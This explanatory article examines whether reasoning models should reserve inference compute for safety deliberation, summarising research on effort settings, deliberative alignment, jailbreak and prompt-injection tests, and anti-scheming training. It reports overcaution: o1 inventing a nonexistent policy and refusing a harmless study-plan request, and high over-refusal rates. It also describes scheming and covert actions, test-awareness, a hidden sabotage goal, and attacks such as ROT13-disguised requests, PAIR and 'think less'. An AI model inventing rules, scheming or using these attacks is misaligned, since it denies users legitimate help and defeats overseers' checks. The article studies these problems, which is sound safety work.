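# Should AI Reasoning Models Reserve Compute for Considering Harms?

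## Thinking budgets and what a reservation for safety would mean

A reasoning model is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that its developer has trained to write a chain of thought before it answers. In this working text, the model may restate a problem, try an approach, check the result, or work out whether its safety rules forbid a request. All of this takes inference compute, the computation used to answer requests rather than to train the model. Companies that sell reasoning models let customers choose, within limits, how much of this compute to buy. A reservation for safety would dedicate part of it to considering harm, and nobody could cut that part to save money or time.

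### From prompt to answer

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a reasoning model works in two stages. In the reasoning stage, the model produces thinking tokens, the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that make up the chain of thought. Each token depends on the prompt and the thinking tokens before it. In the response stage, the model writes the answer, which depends on the prompt and the finished chain of thought. A remark in the chain that the user seems to be requesting malware can therefore change the answer. Without such a remark, the model relies only on habits it acquired in training.

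The model produces tokens in sequence, so longer reasoning costs more and takes more time. OpenAI puts the usual range at a few hundred to tens of thousands of thinking tokens per request. It bills them at the output price and hides their text, but reports their number. Thinking tokens can outnumber the tokens in the answer. A sample reply in Google's *Gemini thinking* has 297 thinking tokens and 171 answer tokens. At the $40 per million output tokens listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, 500 thinking tokens cost 2 cents and 20,000 cost 80 cents. For a business with a million requests a day, the daily cost would be $20,000 at the shorter length and $800,000 at the longer one. Delay matters too, especially in voice and chat products, because the answer cannot start until the first stretch of thinking ends.

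### Who controls the length

The developer is the first to influence how long a model thinks, because training largely determines how long it tends to think about a given kind of request. OpenAI trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the models learn to refine their thinking and recognise mistakes through this process. The developer also chooses the default amount of thinking, which applies unless a customer changes it. Defaults vary widely between developers. According to *Reasoning*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Mistral's current models do no thinking unless a customer asks for it, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro starts at the maximum. Defaults can also change between versions of a model. Claude Opus 5 runs at high effort by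 default and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium, so a customer who upgrades without changing the setting drops one level, according to Anthropic's *Effort*.

Customers influence how much a model thinks mainly through an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high. The table lists the controls on the leading models in late 2026.

| Model | Effort settings | Default | Can the customer switch thinking off? |
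|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | A model-specific selection from a scale that ends at "max" | Medium on the earlier GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models | No; a request for "none" fails |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Low, medium, high, xhigh, max | High | No; a request to disable thinking fails |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Low, medium, high | Medium | Google offers no "minimal" level; low is the lowest |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Low, medium, high, xhigh | High | Google offers no "minimal" level; low is the lowest |

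The last column does not guarantee that some thinking always happens. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". In Anthropic's *adaptive thinking*, the mode that Fable 5.2 always uses, the model determines whether to think about a request and for how long; "always on" means only that the customer cannot disable the mode. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, which introduced its thinking levels, similarly describes them as relative guidelines and not "strict token guarantees". UK AISI notes that the effort setting on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models limits thinking without setting a minimum, and that a prompt the model treats as easy may get zero thinking tokens even at a high setting. None of these controls lets a customer set a minimum number of thinking tokens, let alone a minimum for considering harms.

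Effort affects not only how much the model thinks but also how many files it reads and how much it verifies, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a guide to the company's coding agent. A lower setting can therefore remove an agent's checks on its work as well as its reasoning about that work.

A thinking budget, which limits the number of thinking tokens for one request, sounds more exact. Google offered one on its Gemini 2.5 models, and customers of Gemini 2.5 Pro could choose any figure from 128 to 32,768 tokens. But the June 2026 edition of Google's *Gemini thinking* cautions that the model could exceed the budget or stop short of it, and Google Cloud's *Thinking* calls the budget a "soft upper limit". Anthropic and Google have since deprecated numeric budgets in favour of effort settings, and Fable 5.2 returns an error if a customer tries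 to set a budget.

The cap on total output, which counts thinking and answer together, is still exact. Google describes its version as a hard cutoff that doesn't change how the model allocates its thinking. If the model reaches the cap in the middle of its chain of thought, the customer pays for the tokens and may receive no answer. This failure is fairly benign for safety, since the model stops instead of giving a rushed answer. It is still a nuisance, and OpenAI advises new users to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and outputs. The model can use those tokens to think about anything, so a customer who follows the advice may still get no reasoning about harm.

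Prompt wording and automatic routers also affect how much a model thinks, though they are easier to overlook. An instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stops Claude Fable 5.1 from thinking, but Anthropic found that it did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. An automatic router is software that chooses a model or an effort setting for each request, and it can send a request to a cheaper model without the user noticing. Switching models mid-conversation can also discard earlier thinking. When a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to a model that cannot read its thinking, Anthropic's system drops that thinking. The same happens when a safety classifier, a separate model that checks requests or outputs for harm, declines a request and the customer has arranged for an older Claude model to retry it. The new model would then lack any earlier reasoning about why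 the conversation looked suspicious.

### Budget forcing

Researchers who study the effect of thinking length need firmer control than an effort setting gives. Many use budget forcing, a technique from Muennighoff and colleagues (2025). In the version that Wu and colleagues use, the researcher sets a number of thinking tokens. If the model reaches that number, the software inserts the marker that ends the thinking stage, followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer with what it has worked out so far. If the model would end its thinking sooner, the software replaces the marker with "Wait" so that the model keeps thinking.

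Wu and colleagues tested open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with budget forcing, using budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The method lets a researcher vary only the length of the reasoning while keeping the model and prompt the same. Applying the results to commercial products requires some care, because a model stopped at 100 tokens may be halfway through a sentence, whereas a model trained to be brief, or running at low effort, will have arranged its thinking to fit. Budget forcing also doesn't control what the model thinks about. After "Wait," a model may consider the possible harm in a request, or it may check its arithmetic again.

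### Two error rates

Any claim that thinking makes a model safer rests on two measurements. The attack success rate is the fraction of harmful or adversarial inputs on which the model does what it should not. The over-refusal rate is the fraction of harmless requests that the model refuses. A model can do very well on one by doing very badly on the other.

Suppose a tester writes 50 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones. Some of the harmless ones sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. A model that refuses everything helps with none of the harmful prompts, so its attack success rate is 0%, the best possible score. But it also refuses every harmless prompt, so its over-refusal rate is 100% and it is useless. A model that answers everything has an attack success rate of 100% and an over-refusal rate of 0%. A third model that helps with 4 of the harmful prompts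 and refuses 3 of the harmless ones scores 8% and 6%. It is the only one of the three worth deploying, but it ranks below the model that refuses everything if attack success is the only measure.

Longer thinking could make a model more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests. Its attack success rate would fall, and a tester who measured only that rate would mistake the change for better judgement. An experiment on thinking length should therefore report both the attack success rate and the rate of refusing harmless requests at every length.

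In many published figures, unlike attack success rates, a higher number means a safer model. Wu and colleagues report robustness, which for harmful requests is the share that the model refuses, so 70% robustness is an attack success rate of 30%. OpenAI reports the share of outputs that do not break its content policies. A model that refused everything would score highest on both measures. The choice of prompts matters just as much as the choice of measure. OpenAI builds some of its tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, and says that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. On a sample meant to resemble ordinary traffic, it estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100 outputs. A reservation that looks valuable on a set of hard attacks may therefore prevent very few violations in ordinary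 traffic.

### Three questions inside the word "reserve"

People who propose reserving compute for safety often treat three separate claims as one. A reader can accept the first and reject the other two.

The most basic question is whether more thinking helps at all. A researcher can test this by varying the length of the chain of thought, holding everything else fixed, and measuring both error rates. The answer may well depend on the threat. Wu and colleagues found that larger thinking budgets generally helped against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, but made little difference to how often models refused openly harmful requests.

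It is also unclear whether thinking helps only when it is directed at harm. A model could spend 5,000 tokens on the chemistry of a request and none on what the product is for. It would then have skipped safety deliberation, which means reasoning about whether and how a request or action could cause harm, and what the rules say about it. A fair test would hold the number of tokens fixed and change their subject. Work by Wu and colleagues hints that the subject matters. They attribute the gains against prompt injection mainly to their prompts, which explicitly told the models to ignore other instructions and so gave them a clear rule to apply during the extra thinking.

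Even if directed thinking helps, it may not need a guarantee, because a well-trained model may already deliberate about harm when a request calls for it. A useful test would compare a model that allocates its own thinking with the same model under an enforced minimum, in the conditions where thinking is scarcest: low effort, tight output caps and cheap substitute models. If the two perform alike there, the guarantee uses extra compute without improving the results.

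### Shares and floors

A reservation is any guarantee that some inference compute goes to safety deliberation. It can be a proportional share, which is a percentage of the compute spent, or a floor, which is a fixed minimum whatever the total. For example, a 10% share would reserve 50 tokens on a request with 500 thinking tokens and 2,000 on one with 20,000, while a 200-token floor would reserve 200 on both. A share therefore provides fewer tokens whenever someone lowers the effort setting, which is when a guarantee would matter most. A floor stays the same, but it takes up a larger fraction of the compute on short, simple requests.

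The two forms can also be combined, as the software industry already does for thinking in general. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, converts effort settings into token budgets for models that accept only numbers. According to UK AISI, low effort gets 20% of the cap on output, with a minimum of 1,024 tokens. With a cap of 50,000 tokens, the budget is 10,000. With a cap of 3,000, 20% would be only 600, so the minimum applies. These budgets limit how much a model thinks without guaranteeing that it thinks that much, but a reservation could be calculated the same way.

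Either form of reservation requires someone to count the thinking tokens spent on harms, which is hard to do from outside. OpenAI's customers can see how many thinking tokens a request used but cannot read them, so they cannot tell whether 200 of them concerned harm. The developer can read them but needs a rule for which ones qualify. For example, a sentence about who will use a piece of code may be safety deliberation, ordinary engineering or both.

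The case for a reservation starts with the chain of thought, where reasoning models apply their rules. OpenAI says that reasoning helps its models follow its policies and resist attempts to get around them. Some developers train for this directly through deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and how to reason about them before answering. But the people who control the length of the chain often pay for it, while a bad answer may harm someone else. This gives them a reason to cut thinking whose benefit they don't see, and a reservation would stop them from cutting the thinking about safety.

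The case against reserving compute for safety is that most requests are harmless, so a reservation on every request would spend money and time on questions that need no thought. Current models already vary how much they think depending on the request. A model required to fill a quota may produce stock phrases about safety, or reason its way into refusing requests it should have answered. The same compute might also prevent more harm in a safety classifier than in the chain of thought.

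## Training a model to reason about its safety rules

Guaranteed thinking tokens are of little use to a model that does not know its developer's rules or how to apply them. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared five open reasoning models with chat models from the same families. The reasoning models had learned to think at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The chat models wrote no long chain of thought but had been through safety training. On four sets of harmful requests, the reasoning models were less safe than the chat models at every size. The smallest reasoning model answered safely 35.8% of the time, compared with 81.6% for its chat counterpart. At the largest size, 32 billion parameters, the figures were 68.4% and 88.0%.

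OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues, attributes such failures partly to how models learn their rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's variant, an AI system rates the answers with the help of written principles. Both methods use the rules to decide which answers count as good, but the model in training never sees the rules, whereas deliberative alignment gives it their text. Without that text, a model may see a thousand refusals about explosives and still have to guess what separates a chemistry lesson from a recipe.

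### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI's method has five steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It collects prompts labelled by type of harm and places the relevant rules in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives ahead of the user's message. The model then answers each prompt with the rules in view, and its chain of thought refers to them.
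3. A grader, which is another model that can also see the rules, scores the results. OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, each made up of a prompt, a chain of thought and an answer. The chains still cite rules that the prompts no longer contain, so the model has to learn to recall them.
5. The model practises on further prompts by reinforcement learning, and the same grader supplies the reward.

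OpenAI can produce new training data whenever it changes a rule because people don't have to write the chains of thought or example answers. They check the finished model instead.

The grader's role changes between steps 3 and 5. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, OpenAI selects for good chains of thought only during fine-tuning and avoids doing so during reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for virtuous-looking reasoning could learn to produce it for show. The blog compares this to pupils who are graded on their reflections on their homework and learn to write what the teacher wants to read. A reservation that counted safety-related tokens would then be counting reasoning produced for show.

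Deleting the rules in step 4 also saves compute. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) points out that a prompt containing every policy would be long and slow to process, and the model might still overlook the relevant line. After deliberative alignment, the model recalls the rules it needs while it thinks. However, a very small thinking budget may leave no room for that recall, and the model would then depend on any refusal habits it also learned in the training.

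A model can misremember its safety rules even when it has plenty of room to reason. In the *o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) reported searching about 100,000 responses to synthetic prompts for deceptive behaviour. A monitoring model flagged 180 of them, and in 91 of those the responding model had invented a policy and withheld information to comply with it. In one published example, a user wanted help with a study plan for a university application. The model's reasoning drifted to universities' warnings about cheating, and the model concluded that helping would be "doping" and refused because of a rule that did not exist.

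### A disguised request

OpenAI illustrates the method with a request written in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. In the encoded text, the user asks for an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic website, so that the police cannot find the owner. In the text around it, the user tells the model to answer in plain text and not to print the decoded message.

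The model, o1, first decodes the message. It notes that the user wants to avoid the police and turns to its policy. It reasons that running such a site might be legal, but that helping someone evade law enforcement would facilitate wrongdoing. It then returns to the formatting instructions and considers whether to follow them. It concludes that the user encoded the request to get around the policy, and it refuses in one sentence.

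Part of this chain is ordinary puzzle-solving rather than safety deliberation, because the model had to decode the cipher before it could judge the request. If the first 200 thinking tokens had been reserved for considering harm, the model would have used them on letters it had not yet decoded. A model needs enough general thinking to understand a request, and then some thinking about the rules.

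### What OpenAI measured

The first published results compare the o1 family with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answered without a chain of thought. These models are now old, so the figures matter mainly as the original evidence for the method. OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks with StrongREJECT, which combines harmful requests with known jailbreaks, and scored each model only against the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each request. The best possible score is 1. OpenAI measured over-refusal with XSTest, whose prompts sound dangerous but are harmless.

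| Model | StrongREJECT score | XSTest: harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 92.4% |
| o1-preview | 0.84 | 97.6% |
| o1 | 0.72 | 93.6% |
| o1-mini | 0.83 | 94.8% |

The method was attractive because all three reasoning models resisted jailbreaks far better than GPT-4o without refusing more harmless requests. For o1, however, the improvement on harmless requests was only about one percentage point.

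Later results were more mixed. The *o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that o3-mini scored 0.73 on StrongREJECT against 0.37 for an updated GPT-4o, but both answered 88% of the harmless XSTest prompts. OpenAI also put the models in a public arena where people tried to jailbreak them. Attackers succeeded 3.6% of the time against a near-final o3-mini, 3.7% against o1-mini, 4.0% against GPT-4o and 1.9% against o1. The smaller reasoning models' large lead on the benchmark almost disappeared against human attackers. In another exercise, expert testers rated o1 and o3-mini as safer than GPT-4o, but they also refused 63.5% and 56% of the testers' queries, compared with 34.2% for GPT-4o. OpenAI notes that not every query warranted a refusal.

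The gap may exist partly because the jailbreaks were old. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, observed that people had essentially designed the benchmark attacks for models that did not reason about their rules, and he expected new attacks to target the chain of thought. StrongREJECT also soon lost much of its value for comparing models. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* gives the two models scores of 0.97 and 0.96 on a simpler measure, the share of outputs that were not unsafe.

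These comparisons cannot show how much of the improvement came from thinking at inference time, because o1 and GPT-4o also differ in their training. Guan and colleagues tested this more directly by varying o1's inference compute. Mowshowitz summarises the result as o1 doing "somewhat better" with more compute on a logarithmic scale. If the gains follow that scale, going from 1,000 to 2,000 thinking tokens helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, so the early tokens help most and there is little reason to reserve a large number. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which reports OpenAI's broader attack experiments, also found benefits in many settings but not all.

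### The recipe on open models

STAR-1 shows more clearly what the rules contribute, because Wang and colleagues trained the same models they had started with. They gathered 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left about 41,000. They sorted these into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm, and wrote a policy for each. DeepSeek-R1 then answered every instruction with the matching policy in its prompt. GPT-4o graded each result out of 10 on whether it was safe, used only the relevant rules and had sound logic. Only 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three, and the team kept 1,000 of them, chosen for variety.

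Fine-tuning on those 1,000 examples raised the smallest model's average safety score from 35.8% to 90.3%, and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 68.4% to 96.1%. The average gain across the five models was 40 percentage points, while scores on mathematics, coding and science tests fell by an average of 1.1 points. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight graphics processors.

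The models could already write long chains of thought, so the improvement came from training them to use those chains differently. If a model has never learned to reason about its safety rules, 45 minutes of fine-tuning will probably improve its safety more than reserving a share of every customer's thinking tokens. But the four safety benchmarks count only unsafe answers, so they don't measure over-refusal, which may also have risen.

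### Reasoning that wavers

The quality of the example reasoning matters a great deal. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026) first trained smaller models to imitate safe answers from DeepSeek-R1, along with the reasoning behind them. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model was still vulnerable to PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites a jailbreak based on the target's replies. The attack's success rate fell only from 66% to 54%.

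Zhang and colleagues read the training examples and found chains of thought that failed to identify the harm, listed dangerous details while explaining the refusal, or contradicted the final answer. In some, the model hesitated over the harmful request itself. The most troublesome pattern was a subtler one they call weak vacillation. Suppose a jailbreak asks the model to play a rogue chemist who explains how to build a bomb. In a chain with weak vacillation, the model firmly rejects the bomb instructions, then debates whether it could still play the chemist. The chain contains nothing harmful, but a model trained on it learns to look for ways to comply in part.

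After a safety classifier removed the examples it judged unsafe, the share showing weak vacillation rose from 33% to 66%, because the classifier mostly discarded other kinds. To test whether weak vacillation mattered, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on sets of 250 examples. Removing every other bad pattern brought no improvement, but removing weak vacillation as well cut attack success from 45.0% to 21.0%.

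Only 6.6% of the original examples were free of all the bad patterns, so filtering would have discarded most of the data. Zhang and colleagues instead changed the prompt they used to generate the data with DeepSeek-R1. The new prompt required the model to refuse harmful requests immediately, without looking for other ways to satisfy them, even in fiction. The table gives averages calculated from the scores they report for four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

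| Training examples | PAIR attack success rate | Over-refusal rate on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1's safe answers, default prompt | 63.0% | 1.9% |
| Prompt that tells R1 to consider safety | 26.0% | 5.5% |
| Prompt that also forbids wavering and contradiction | 13.0% | 7.5% |
| Short reasoning written by GPT-4o | 13.5% | 6.9% |
| Fixed template covering eight types of harm | 7.0% | 9.4% |
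| A stock refusal with no reasoning | 38.5% | 4.8% |

Wavering accounts for only part of the headline fall from 63.0% to 13.0%. Most of the drop came from telling DeepSeek-R1 to consider safety at all, and the prompt that produced the last 13 points of the drop targeted contradictions as well as wavering. The 250-example experiment is better evidence about wavering itself. The safer models also refused about four times as many harmless requests as models trained on the default data. The attack tests used only 50 harmful questions, so each question changes a model's score by two points.

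In the lower half of the table, short reasoning protected the models about as well as long reasoning, which bears directly on how much reasoning to reserve for considering harms. Zhang and colleagues found that both followed the same basic steps of analysing the problem, checking the policy and planning the reply. The longer chains added speculation, such as that the user might just be curious, but this rarely changed the verdict.

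Training models on stock refusals, with no reasoning, had uneven results. PAIR still succeeded 64% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 2% of the time against Qwen3-14B, whose score on a coding test fell from 63.9% to 25.9%. A few sentences that apply the rules therefore seem worth having, and several pages may add little. Requiring a model to keep thinking after it had reached the right verdict could even cause the wavering that Zhang and colleagues removed. This is a guess, because their experiments changed the training data and did not force models to think longer.

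### What remains of the original model

Training on good reasoning does not fully replace what a model learned before. Pathmanathan and Huang applied deliberative alignment to six small models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using examples written by seven stronger models. They then sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. In many cases where a trained model's single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe, so the model had learned the right behaviour but did not produce it reliably.

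The researchers suspected that the unsafe answers came from the student's original version, the base model. To check, they measured how differently the two versions would have continued each text. At every token, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and equals zero when they match. For a text of L tokens, the average is:

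average divergence = (1/L) × [D₁ + D₂ + … + D_L]

where each D compares the trained student with its base model at one position. Unsafe answers had a lower average, which means that the student was behaving more like its old self when it wrote them. The averages for safe and unsafe answers overlapped, however, because most words in an answer have no bearing on its safety.

A second measure separated them better. A model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers. Pathmanathan and Huang compared the student's list with the base model's at the last token of each answer, using cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two lists point in nearly the same direction. They then chose whichever of the eight answers was least similar to the base model. Attack success fell by 28.2%, 31.3% and 35.4% on three benchmarks, and the method still helped after a further round of reinforcement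 learning. Choosing the answer in which the student was most confident raised attack success by 46% to 87%.

Selecting from eight answers is another way to use compute for safety, instead of a longer chain of thought. It takes roughly eight times as much compute as producing one answer, and it lowered scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge by 7.6% and 11.4%, respectively. The finding may also be weaker for large commercial models. The student models here were small and learned their reasoning from other models, whereas OpenAI's method trains a model on chains written by a capable reasoning model of the same type.

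### Rules against covert behaviour

Refusing a harmful request is a single, fairly simple decision, but an AI agent that works for hours can cause harm that no user asked for. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, used deliberative alignment on this problem. They targeted scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. They measured covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information".

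The researchers wrote a short set of principles that forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and treat doubtful cases as violations. If the model cannot comply, it must refuse and raise the problem openly. The researchers trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about these principles before acting, using a narrow range of situations, then tested the models in more than 180 environments that other researchers had built separately. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

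In conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use, the rate of deception fell by less, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI used a different method for that measurement and warns against comparing the figures directly. The result is still a reason to doubt that the thirtyfold reduction applies to ordinary use.

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that o3 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of its chains of thought before anti-scheming training and 4.5% afterwards. For o4-mini, the rate rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. When the researchers removed such remarks from o3's reasoning, the model took more covert actions, and when they inserted them, it took fewer. Some of the measured improvement may therefore disappear in real use. The increase in these remarks looks too small to explain all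 of the improvement, since it was only about two percentage points for o3, while covert actions fell by more than 12. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and researchers can't count those cases.

In some of the remaining failures, the model never reasoned about the principles, and guaranteed safety deliberation might have helped. In others, it considered the principles and acted covertly anyway, or, very rarely, invented new ones to suit itself. Extra thinking tokens might not have changed those outcomes. Apollo Research also found that later training on tasks such as coding raised o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%, and that the model began to treat the principles a little more like suggestions. A developer would need to repeat its safety tests after each round of training, even if the compute reserved for safety had not changed.

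### When the goals or the rules are wrong

Everything so far assumes that the rules are good and that the model is willing to follow them. Mowshowitz objects that deliberative alignment cannot make either assumption true. In this view, the method suits a well-intentioned model that makes mistakes within a written framework, because careful thought will remove the mistakes, but a model with bad goals would use the same careful thought to pursue them more effectively. Mowshowitz compares the method to telling someone to slow down and consult the manual of regulations, which works only if that person broadly agrees with you about what is right and the manual reflects it. Another worry is that models generate and grade their own training examples without human feedback. An early error could become entrenched, and the human checks at the end would catch only errors that people can see.

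Guan and colleagues had a narrower aim. In their paper, reprinted in *LLMs之o3*, they say that OpenAI's policies will keep changing, and that learning to follow the current ones precisely builds the skill of aligning a model with any policy, which would matter most where the stakes were very high. They also warn that more capable models could develop goals their developers never intended. Mowshowitz accepts that the method works well against jailbreaks and that the paper does not try to solve the deeper problem. The disagreement is over how far developers can rely on the method as models become more capable.

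OpenAI and Apollo Research tested a small part of the objection. They first trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, which made it more likely to act covertly even in unrelated tasks. Anti-scheming training then largely suppressed the hidden goal, although determined testers could still find cases where the model broke the principles to pursue it. So the training can restrain a bad goal and not just correct honest mistakes, at least in a model that doesn't try to resist. The researchers did not create a model that would try to fool the training process, which is the case that worries Mowshowitz most.

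Bad rules are a more immediate problem, and extra deliberation can make their effects worse by leading the model to apply them more consistently. Astral Codex Ten argues that the written rules deserve much closer attention for this reason, especially those on who has the final say when the developer, a government and the user want different things. A compute reservation guarantees the model time to consult those rules, so anyone evaluating a reservation needs to read the rules as well as check how many tokens are reserved.

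## Measuring whether longer thinking stops attacks

A model that knows its safety rules may still fail to apply them under attack. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether extra thinking helps by attacking two early reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, at several levels of inference compute. They raised the level by requesting more reasoning. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what form an attack would take, and they added no special defensive prompts except in the image tests. Any improvement should therefore have come from the extra thinking.

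### OpenAI's attacks on o1

The researchers varied both the model's compute and the attacker's resources. Depending on the attack, the resource was the amount of text the attacker could insert, the number of attempts, the number of instructions planted in a web page, or the computation spent tuning an attack on the model's internals. One attacker, an AI system built around a smaller reasoning model, could try up to 25 times and learn from each failure. Varying both matters because extra thinking might only increase the resources an attack needs, and a determined attacker could supply them.

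| Task | Attacker's aim | Effect of more thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems, from simple sums to competition questions | A particular wrong answer | Success tended towards zero |
| Factual questions answered from a web page | A set word in place of the answer | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| Requests covered by a clear-cut OpenAI rule | A breach of the rule | Success fell |
| Forbidden requests combined with known jailbreaks | Harmful help | Resistance rose almost steadily |
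| Forbidden requests that the attacker could reword | Information relevant to the original request | Little evidence of any benefit |
| Naming the object in an altered image | A wrong name | Errors fell but remained common |

The maths tasks are easy to score, though they look remote from real harm. The model had to solve a problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted it to answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Longer attacks worked better, but for any given length, the success rate tended towards zero as the model thought more.

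Attack success did not always fall steadily as compute increased. In some tests, an attack failed when the model had very little compute, succeeded when it had slightly more, and failed again only when it had much more. The attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, and Zaremba and colleagues suggest that at the lowest level it lacked the compute to solve the problem first. A very small compute floor could leave a model in the middle range, where it can carry out a hostile instruction but has not thought enough to reject it.

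The researchers also tried attacks they had tuned using the model's internals, which ordinary customers cannot access. More thinking helped in nearly all of these tasks too, although a large enough attack still worked well at every level of thinking they tested. The model struggled most when its own task was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

### Clear rules and arguable ones

Zaremba and colleagues call the maths and web-page tasks unambiguous because anyone can tell whether the attack succeeded. In an ambiguous task, even human evaluators often disagree about whether an answer is harmful or breaks the policy. For example, general advice on avoiding online tracking could help a journalist protect a source or a criminal hide from the police.

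This distinction explains most of the difference among OpenAI's results. The researchers combined 60 clearly forbidden requests from StrongREJECT, the jailbreak benchmark from the o1 evaluations, with 35 known jailbreaks. More compute made the models substantially more resistant to these attacks. When the researchers let the AI attacker freely reword forbidden requests from the same benchmark, it succeeded within a few attempts at every compute level.

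OpenAI attributes the second result to a mismatch between its policy and the automated grader. The attacker could often find a version of the question that the policy allowed the model to answer, but the grader still counted the answer as a success because it related to the original request. In one case, the grader marked a model's answer about plagiarism as illicit help, although the researchers found nothing illegal in it.

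That explanation is plausible, but the permitted answers may still be harmful. If an answer is useless to a wrongdoer, the grader was wrong to count the attack as a success. If it is useful, the policy has a gap, and even a model that follows the policy perfectly will give the answer. Longer thinking would not change the measured rate in either case. A tester who finds that extra compute has no effect should read a sample of the "successful" attacks before concluding that the model needs more compute or that compute doesn't help.

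Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack. The model must be able to separate the parts of its input, such as instructions and data. There must be rules for what it may do and how to settle conflicts. The model must know those rules, and it must be able to apply them to cases unlike its training examples. The experiments provide evidence that more compute helps with the last condition, but they do not address the other three. The researchers compare their work to testing judges under a clear law that someone else has to write. Reserving compute gives a model more time to apply its rules but cannot fix badly written ones, and if a rule is arguable, the model may give the same answer after 5,000 tokens as after 500.

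### Forty human attackers

OpenAI also asked 40 human testers to attack o1-preview at five compute levels. The testers tried to make the model break its policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. They did not know which level they were facing, and OpenAI randomised the order of the levels and rotated the testers between batches. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. OpenAI then tested each level on the 80 prompts that had succeeded at the other four.

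| Compute level | Transferred attacks that succeeded | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (1) | 36% | 11.0 |
| Level 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| Level 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| Level 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest (5) | 19% | 22.6 |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The three middle levels barely differed on this measure, though level 2 did slightly better than levels 3 and 4. For transferred attacks, almost all the improvement came by level 3. Each step from level 3 to level 5 changed the result by about one prompt in 80.

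The averages are also fairly noisy. If every attempt had the same chance of working, an average based on 20 successes would have a standard error of three or four attempts at the middle levels. On that assumption, the gap between 15.6 and 16.8 could easily be chance, while the gap between 11.0 and 22.6 is about twice its standard error, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence of a real difference.

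The choice of prompts may also account for some of the transfer test's drop from 36% to 19%. The lowest compute level was tested on prompts that had beaten models with more compute, and the highest level on prompts that had beaten models with less. Prompts that beat a harder target may be stronger.

These results support avoiding the lowest level more strongly than they support using the highest. They can't be used to work out how many tokens to reserve, because OpenAI labels the levels only from 1 to 5. Neither measure captures over-refusal.

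### Attacks on the thinking itself

If thinking protects a model, an attacker has a reason to interfere with it. Zaremba and colleagues looked at two forms of interference.

In the first attack, which the researchers call "think less", the attacker persuades the model to cut its reasoning short, which weakens its defence. The attack greatly reduced the compute that o1-mini used and made the model much easier to break. It worked less well against o1-preview, though the researchers warn that a different version might succeed against that model.

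This is a good argument for a floor. A prompt can counteract an effort setting, but it cannot lower a minimum that software outside the model enforces. A proportional share gives much less protection, because it shrinks when an attacker shortens the model's thinking.

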